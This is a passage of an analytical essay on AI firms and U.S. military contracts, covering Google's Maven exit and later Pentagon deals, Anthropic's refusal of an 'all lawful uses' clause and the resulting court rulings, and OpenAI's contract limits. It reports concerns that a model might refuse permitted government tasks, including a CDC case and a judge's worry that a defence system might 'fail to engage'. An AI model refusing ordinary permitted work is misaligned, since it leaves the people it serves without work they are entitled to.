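Google's exit seems to have affected who built Maven more than when it was built. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had been fading, and a Maven veteran told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". Palantir resembles the keener chemist who would take George's job in Bernard Williams's story, since Cukor asked it for a display and it wanted to do the data analysis as well. But Google might have gone just as far, since its engineers were already considering "more challenging use-cases" in 2017 and Cukor had wanted a targeting map from them too.

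The argument that Google's refusal set a norm is strongest within the company itself. For several years Google had a public standard that its employees could cite against it, and in October 2018 it decided not to bid for the JEDI contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Refusal also reduced Google's own contribution to drone strikes, regardless of what other companies did. The same argument is the best defence of the Leahy law.

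The industry shows little sign of a norm against such work. Several large companies had competed for the original contract, and Microsoft and Amazon took up similar work soon after Google gave it up. The replacement argument was therefore right that the military would get its software. As in Jonathan Glover's example of the bandits, one refusal achieved little because each supplier could count on the others to accept. Apple's purchase of Google's replacement stopped the work on Google's old algorithms because it took that supplier out of the market too, but by then the Pentagon had others.

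### What refusal cost

Google's documented loss of revenue is small. It kept the $15 million contract until it ended, and the $50 million that went to Microsoft and Amazon roughly indicates how much follow-on work Google gave up. The figure of $250 million a year was a saleswoman's forecast. Palantir's later contracts are far larger, but Google would have had to build a successful product and win them.

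Google gave up less than JEDI's $10 billion value suggests, because the Pentagon awarded the contract to Microsoft in 2019 and scrapped it in 2021 (Nix and Capaccio, 2021). Google also might not have won it, because it lacked some of the required security certifications. A spokesperson said Google could have bid for portions if the Pentagon had split the contract, according to Gizmodo, so the principles were not the only obstacle. In December 2022, Google won a share of the $9 billion replacement alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle (Copp and O'Brien, 2022).

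The harm to Google from accepting the work is harder to measure. The 2018 letter warned that Maven would damage Google's ability to compete for talent, and Greene said that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Android Authority (2018). The dozen resignations are documented, but the wider damage to recruitment has only been asserted, because neither Google nor the protesters published figures on candidates who turned the company down.

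### The end of the pledge

Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, Manyika and Hassabis (2025) explained the change on behalf of Google's research division and Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI had developed rapidly since 2018 and become a general-purpose technology, almost as common as mobile phones. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, said that democracies should lead, and called on companies and governments with shared values to work together.

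The first reason supports rewriting a list of banned products, since a general-purpose model has no single purpose to ban, but it does not explain why Google could no longer promise to stay out of weapons. The second is a serious argument for working with democratic armies, and someone who accepts it may think the 2018 pledge was a mistake. But it justifies helping a democracy in general, and gives little guidance on which uses a supplier should still refuse.

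Later that year, Google signed one of several Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each, according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. It also provided Gemini, its main AI model, for unclassified military work. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", and on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

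According to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, the agreement says that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, added that Google has to remove its safety filters if they block something lawful that the government wants to do.

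### The protest of 2026

On 27 April 2026, the day before the agreement became public, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *We call on you, Sundar* (2026). They argued that Google could neither see nor stop harmful uses on a classified network, so only refusing all classified work would keep it from contributing to them. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reproduces the passage. Microsoft had limited sight of how Unit 8200 used its services even on servers Microsoft owned, which supports the employees' claim that Google could not see harmful uses.

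Google went ahead and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had since reached about 1,000 signatures, but that many colleagues still did not know about the agreement because Google had never clearly announced it internally. The roughly 1,000 signatures were about a quarter of the 2018 total, and the company had more than doubled in size since then.

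Several employees resigned. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, left in June after trying to stop the deal from inside. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director also left that month. In October the researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned, followed by Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she also objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel, signed in 2021 while the weapons pledge was still in force.

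Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns, forbids retaliation, and reviews all its public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles. Resignations may also weaken the next protest, because the people who leave are the ones most likely to object.

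Laura Nolan, an engineer who quit over Maven, thinks employees have lost much of their power since 2018. Layoffs have made them easier to replace, and she says Google closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network they had used to organise. By 2026, Google also had more to lose by giving in. Maven had been one small contract near its end, but the Pentagon was now a major customer and had just punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms, which other large suppliers had accepted. Staff pressure had worked on Maven, but it failed when the stakes were higher and a check on Google mattered more.

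The pledge lasted six years and eight months. Google could drop it without asking anyone, and did so once it wanted work that the old wording might have prevented. Afterwards, according to Turner, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". Google (2026) says in its annual report on responsible AI that it "updated" them. Hassabis may have meant that the underlying values were the same, but employees can hold the company to a promise not to build weapons much more easily than to a promise to weigh benefits against risks.

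## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Unlike Google's 2018 pledge, Anthropic's limits were part of the terms on which the American military used Claude, so the Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to remove them. The Pentagon asked for it in autumn 2025, but Anthropic refused to give up the last two limits. In February 2026 the government banned Anthropic from federal work and declared it a risk to national security, measures Google had not faced when it gave up Project Maven.

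### From the first deployments to the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the relationship between the two. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects. By mid-July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years.

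A use restriction is a contract term or company policy that bars customers from using a product in certain ways. Anthropic set looser restrictions for military customers than for everyone else. By January 2026, military customers could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but Anthropic had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It had no technical means of enforcing its military usage policy or seeing what the military asked Claude to do. In Microsoft's case, the limit was a promise not to look at Unit 8200's files.

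In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the vendor. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. From early December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered officials to put the clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

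Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it allows the government to exclude the supplier from defence work. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

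### The two exclusions

Amodei replied publicly two days later. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave a separate reason for each exclusion. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

Amodei supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence but objected on principle to mass domestic surveillance. The American government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own, and until recently nobody had the staff to combine them for a whole population. A powerful model could automatically assemble them into a detailed picture of every person's life. Amodei argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

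He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. He also wanted proper oversight of such weapons and said that this oversight did not yet exist.

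Better models would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen the objection to surveillance, because a more reliable Claude would be less likely to attack the wrong vehicle and better at piecing together a citizen's private life. If the Pentagon had wanted to compromise, a testing programme with an agreed standard of reliability could have led to a deal on weapons. A deal on surveillance would have needed a change in the law or a lasting limit in the contract.

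### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that the elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect a president and a Congress, Congress passes laws on war and surveillance, and courts enforce them, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could add its own rules, the military's powers would depend on the opinions of whichever companies made its tools. A supplier with worse judgment than Anthropic could use the same right to withhold its model from the defence of an ally it disliked. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises a brief that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, filed in support of the Pentagon. The brief argued that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

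The institute added that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and nobody can list in advance everything a model will refuse. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a military crew under fire couldn't wait for a fix.

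Michael also told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. If a swarm of drones were approaching a ship, and the only defence fast enough to stop it chose its targets without a human, an officer who wanted to use Claude for this would, on Michael's account, first have to reach someone at Anthropic. The company might not answer in time, even if it always granted the exception.

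Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from defence work either, because other contractors had built it into their products. Michael told CNBC in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The court record shows a much narrower set of bans, since Anthropic had offered to drop all but two. But his underlying point, that a restriction on one supplier can affect companies that never agreed to it, is sound.

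### Anthropic's reply

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that, as far as it knew, the two exclusions had not hindered the military's use of Claude. The exclusions limited what Anthropic would sell, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

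This is a good answer as long as other suppliers exist, and Hegseth said there were many. A government's authority from voters entitles it to choose its suppliers and insist on its terms, but it doesn't oblige every company to accept them. If the military cannot do without one company's product, Congress can pass a law compelling its sale, as it has for some emergencies. The argument would be weaker if Anthropic were the only company with a usable model, because its refusal would then work much like a veto.

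On weapons, Anthropic also had relevant expertise, since a manufacturer knows how its product fails and often tells buyers what not to use it for. The Pentagon could reply that it tests models too and can judge their reliability. On surveillance, Anthropic mostly disagreed with Congress about what the law should allow, so the argument that elected officials should decide seems to count more heavily against it. But voters cannot easily punish a government for surveillance they don't know about, so a supplier has more reason to set its own limits on domestic surveillance than on most military uses.

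Anthropic also responded to the fear of sabotage on technical grounds. It delivers a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. After that, Anthropic cannot alter the model or switch it off. To update it, Anthropic must deliver a whole new model, which the Pentagon can test and reject. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence to contradict this account, and the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. Anthropic could still train a model to refuse certain requests before delivering it, and testing might not reveal this.

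### The sanctions

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline had passed, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that he was having it designated a supply chain risk. He also forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban meant that a company selling boots to the army could not pay for Claude to help with its advertising. The government later conceded that no law gave Hegseth the power to impose the ban.

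On 2 March, one business day after the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk that Anthropic posed, and on 3 March Hegseth signed designations under two laws. The Pentagon's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment instead, although he was also negotiating the contract. He was a party to the dispute and produced a hostile file on the other side, whereas in Operation Paperclip the agency that wanted the scientists had produced favourable files on them.

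Michael's emails are hard to reconcile with his memo. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, he wrote to Amodei about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Congress passed two laws to keep dangerous technology out of government systems, and the newer one is broader. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares their wording.

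| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
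| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin's case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. On 26 March she suspended all the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the judges, who weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. Anthropic could therefore work with civilian agencies but not with the Pentagon, and defence contractors could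 use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. The law targets hidden sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly and argued for them. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on particular contract terms.

She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric in their posts. Anthropic had kept the same exclusions for two years while the government praised its work and gave it security clearances. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern about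 Anthropic until the dispute became public.

The government replied that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the sanctions came only after he refused the clause. It also pointed out that it had kept negotiating after his public statements. Lin thought the negotiations supported Anthropic's case, because Michael would not have been trying to sign a contract with Anthropic if he had really feared it would commit sabotage.

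The government had also skipped required steps. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would be enough, but did not explain which ones he had considered. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the ban took effect. A week and a half before Lin ruled, the D.C. Circuit had found that the Pentagon owed Hesai, a Chinese company, notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company", and Lin saw no reason to give an American company less protection.

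Lin did not give Anthropic everything it asked for. The company lost its claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao did not think the 2018 law required a bad motive. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover training a model to refuse certain tasks. They also said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case, because that case concerned a different law.

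As evidence of a risk, the majority cited Claude's refusal to perform some tasks for government users and a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". On this view, the Pentagon did not have to wait for such a failure, because it already knew that Anthropic trained limits into its models and that the two disagreed about what those limits should be.

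The two courts described Anthropic's control over the model differently. Lin emphasised that the military usage policy was only a contractual promise, which Anthropic could not enforce technically, while Katsas emphasised that Anthropic could enforce restrictions through training. Both descriptions are partly right. Anthropic trains Claude Gov and could in principle train a new version to refuse more, but it cannot change the copy that the Pentagon already has. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a comparison of the rulings by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the D.C. Circuit relied on the earlier refusals even though Anthropic had since resolved them.

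The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, holding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on AI policy. The wording of the two laws cannot explain why Lin disagreed, because both courts were judging the motives behind the same dispute. The refusal must have mattered, since Hegseth had set his deadline for accepting the clause. It is enough to explain why the Pentagon would replace a supplier, but not why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor's private business, which makes much more sense as a punishment. Lin was reviewing that ban, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion.

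Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed the 2018 law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

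Henderson has the stronger argument about consequences. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, at least those for help making nerve gas. If all such training counts as manipulation, the law gives the Pentagon a possible case against any developer, and nothing but its own restraint limits which ones it pursues. The majority could reply that the Pentagon must still show that there is a significant risk to national security and that milder measures would not work. Those requirements offer some protection, but the judges deferred heavily to Hegseth on both.

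The ruling also makes it harder for a developer to enforce its limits. A developer that relies on a contract alone may never learn that the customer has broken the terms, especially on a classified network. But if it trains the model to refuse, the government can cite that training as evidence of a supply chain risk. The developer can reduce this danger by telling the customer exactly which refusals it has trained and letting the customer test them, though that may not be enough, because the D.C. Circuit did not require secrecy to find a risk.

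### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, with either the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists Anthropic's four arguments. Anthropic contends that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth evaded the law's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on fair procedure, and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

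Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The America First Policy Institute opposed it, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with the majority's reading of the law, which would apply to many suppliers besides Anthropic.

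Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most requests for a full-court hearing. The court had not announced a decision by then, so the Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude.

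### What refusing cost Anthropic

The agreement Anthropic risked was worth at most $200 million over two years. The sanctions threatened far more revenue, because many of Anthropic's other customers also sell to the government. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic to ask how the sanctions would affect them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its civilian work with the Food and Drug Administration.

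Anthropic told Lin that the full sanctions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut this estimate, but it was Anthropic's own and assumed that all the measures would take effect. Lin blocked the broadest of them within a month. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian daily Adevărul that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera, notes that no court has confirmed Anthropic's claim to have lost billions.

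The company kept growing during the dispute. The government cited news reports from April and June about Anthropic's rising revenue, but Lin gave them little weight because her order was already protecting the company. In November, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock market listing. Its shares opened at $111.50. By the next morning, when Michael repeated his accusation on CNBC, they had dropped below $88 but were still above the offer price of $83.

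These figures show that Anthropic could survive a partly blocked sanction. A smaller developer might not have lasted the four weeks before the first court order, and a developer that sold mainly to defence contractors would have suffered more from the ban that remained. Before refusing a government's terms, a company should therefore estimate how many of its other customers would leave if the government told them to.

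The effect on Anthropic's public standing is less clear. Former military leaders, civil liberties groups and 38 employees of major AI companies supported the company in court, while the America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. The support for Anthropic must have improved its standing with the people it wants to recruit. But groups that file briefs already care about the issue, so they are a poor guide to what the public thinks.

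Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar punishment, without any findings or process first. Amodei had hoped for a common line among developers on Gulf money, and suppliers would need one even more when facing a government that can replace any of them. Retaliation therefore does wider harm, because punishing the first company to refuse makes the others less likely to join it.

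### What refusing achieved

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for either of the two excluded purposes. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, that refusal matters even though other developers accepted the Pentagon's clause. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the sanctions, and Google followed two months later. The Pentagon had similarly found other companies for Maven.

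American forces still used Claude in the war with Iran after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. They had also used it in January in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Al Jazeera's reporting in Adevărul. Anthropic could not have withdrawn the copies the Pentagon already held, and it did not want to. Amodei had offered to keep the models available for as long as a handover took, to avoid disrupting operations.

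A sudden withdrawal in wartime might have endangered soldiers and civilians, so the offer was reasonable. It also made clear that Anthropic objected to two uses, not to the military or its wars. The two exclusions will do little to reassure someone who thinks the war with Iran was wrong, because Anthropic was willing to help with almost everything else. By November, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

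Anthropic's best leverage was Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and offered it for defensive work through its Project Glasswing programme. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos around that time, according to press reports that Lin cites, even though the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency, was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

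Lin saw this as further proof that the government did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its systems. It is good evidence against the sabotage theory, but weaker evidence against the narrower theory that the D.C. Circuit accepted. An official could believe both that Claude might refuse to fire a weapon and that Mythos is excellent at finding software flaws without contradiction, since neither of Anthropic's exclusions applies to repairing software. Michael drew this distinction in May, when he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

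Demand for Mythos brought Anthropic back into talks with the White House but did not get the designation lifted. On 20 November, when agencies were already using the new model, Michael said the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

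## OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, within hours of Hegseth's move to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it had kept both of Anthropic's exclusions and added a third. The administration had just accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, so it seemed odd that the Pentagon would accept the same limits from a competitor. The clauses OpenAI published may explain this, because they tie most of the limits to laws and policies that the government interprets, including some of the Pentagon's own policies.

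### Why OpenAI signed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company had previously stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready. It gives two main reasons for the agreement: American forces need strong AI models because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems, and OpenAI wanted to calm the quarrel between the Pentagon and AI developers. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government that it opposed the designation.

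OpenAI asked for these things but did not make them conditions of signing. It had a lot of leverage on 27 February, when the Pentagon was about to cut off Claude and wanted another supplier. By signing that day, OpenAI gave the Pentagon a replacement and removed much of the pressure to compromise with Anthropic. A harder bargain might have failed, though, since xAI had also reached a classified agreement in February, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a letter to Hegseth that July.

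The designation went ahead the following week. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Pentagon official said Anthropic had refused a reasonable discussion because of "personal vendettas". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 2 March that the company should not have rushed the announcement. He wrote that OpenAI had been trying to avoid a much worse outcome, but it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

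### The exclusions and the clauses behind them

OpenAI says the Pentagon may not use its technology for:

- mass domestic surveillance
- directing autonomous weapons systems
- high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens

The published clauses are weaker than this list. They begin by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that these qualifications barely narrow the permission. "Applicable law" repeats "lawful", and the Pentagon decides what its operations require and can largely write its own safety protocols.

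The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Suppose an officer wants the model to identify enemy vehicles and order drones to strike them without anyone approving each strike. Anthropic's exclusion would forbid this, but OpenAI's clause would forbid it only if a law, regulation, or Department policy required human control.

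No American law bans lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren points out. The main rule is a Pentagon directive, which requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon could decide that a commander exercises enough judgment when he launches the drones, or rewrite the directive. Either way, the clause might no longer prevent the strikes.

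The clause also mentions the directive's requirement for rigorous testing before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld read this as a description of current policy, not a promise. A court might give it more weight, because judges usually assume that the parties included each sentence in a contract for a purpose. But even a binding duty to test a weapon would not require anyone to keep a human in charge of it.

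OpenAI's third exclusion similarly bars the model from taking over high-stakes decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same laws and policies. The clause does not require human approval for any other decisions.

Several lawyers reached similar conclusions. Charlie Bullock, who also analysed Google's agreement, told Howard and Versweyveld that the Pentagon had promised only to follow the law and its own policies, which it can change whenever it wants. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who had called the additional language "window dressing".

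The original surveillance clause required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with the main laws and orders on intelligence gathering. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The digital rights group EFF asked what "unconstrained" meant and who would decide.

The larger difficulty, which Amodei had raised, is that agencies may lawfully buy Americans' data in bulk and have AI analyse it. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, made the same point to Fortune (2026) about OpenAI's deal. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to get location records from a phone company, but the Defense Intelligence Agency decided that the ruling did not apply to records it bought. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with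 OpenAI, explained* quotes the agency's memo.

OpenAI's spokesperson told The Verge, whose article TechYes reposted, that the Pentagon could not use the system to analyse Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Those words would make a good contract clause, but they came from a spokesperson. In a dispute, the Pentagon could insist on the looser wording it had agreed to.

### The additions of 2 March

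After several days of public criticism, Altman asked Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. They agreed to add two sentences. The first provides that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this forbids deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially bought personal data.

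This was a real improvement on the earlier clause, which covered only "private information" and so, as Axios pointed out, left out the location, browsing and financial records that brokers sell. Under the new wording, if an officer gives the model a woman's name and a purchased file of phone locations and asks where she has been, he is deliberately tracking her. He can no longer argue that the file was not private because anyone could have bought it.

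The Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over purchased data. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes the Pentagon's negotiator complaining that Anthropic wanted to keep the department from using any public database. Three days later, the Pentagon accepted a limit on purchased data from OpenAI. It may have changed its mind under public pressure or thought the new wording would allow most of what it wanted.

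The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for a narrow reading. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, gives the example of location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were Americans, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans. It could say that it was looking for foreigners and collected the Americans' data incidentally, as American agencies have long said about their surveillance programmes.

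Tillipman (2026), a specialist in procurement law, makes the same objection in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. The word "intentionally" may make compliance depend on how officials describe a task rather than on what the model produces. She suggests that the contract should define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or at least require special handling when such results appear.

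The government has also argued for more than a decade that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. Laperruque worries that the government could use this argument to justify using the model to profile everyone who visited a certain website. The second sentence makes that harder, because it covers the "use" of purchased data as well as its procurement. But it covers only use that amounts to tracking, surveillance or monitoring, and OpenAI has published no definition of those terms.

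OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this meaningful because the NSA has run many of the programmes that civil liberties groups fear most. He asks what happens in a task force that includes NSA staff, and whether the agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run a request for it.

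Poulson reports that OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, when it made the announcement. Paul Nakasone, a retired general on OpenAI's board, once led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement, but it suggests that a ban on named agencies may not cover organisations that work closely with them.

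### Whether a contract can fix today's law

OpenAI assured the public that a change in the law would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". When a user on X asked which words in the contract had this effect, Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, quoted the clause on autonomous weapons. She said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing.

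Howard and Versweyveld answer that American courts normally take such a phrase to mean the law at the time a party acts. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a contractual requirement for savings banks to obey "all applicable statutes" included statutes passed later. Companies that want the law at signing to keep governing a contract, mostly foreign investors dealing with governments, write an explicit "freezing clause", and OpenAI's published text has none.

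OpenAI's best evidence is that the contract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but that date appears in the sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. OpenAI has not published the whole contract, so a freezing clause could exist elsewhere, though the company would have had good reason to quote it when challenged.

Howard and Versweyveld go further and doubt that a freezing clause would bind the government. They cite *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), about a couple who had received free railway passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress later banned free passes, and the couple lost them. The case shows that a contract cannot stop Congress from forbidding something, but it does not rule out a promise by the Pentagon to refrain from something Congress allows. If a new law permitted autonomous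 weapons, the Pentagon could still keep a promise not to use OpenAI's models in them, just as a tenant can keep a promise not to own a dog even though owning one is legal.

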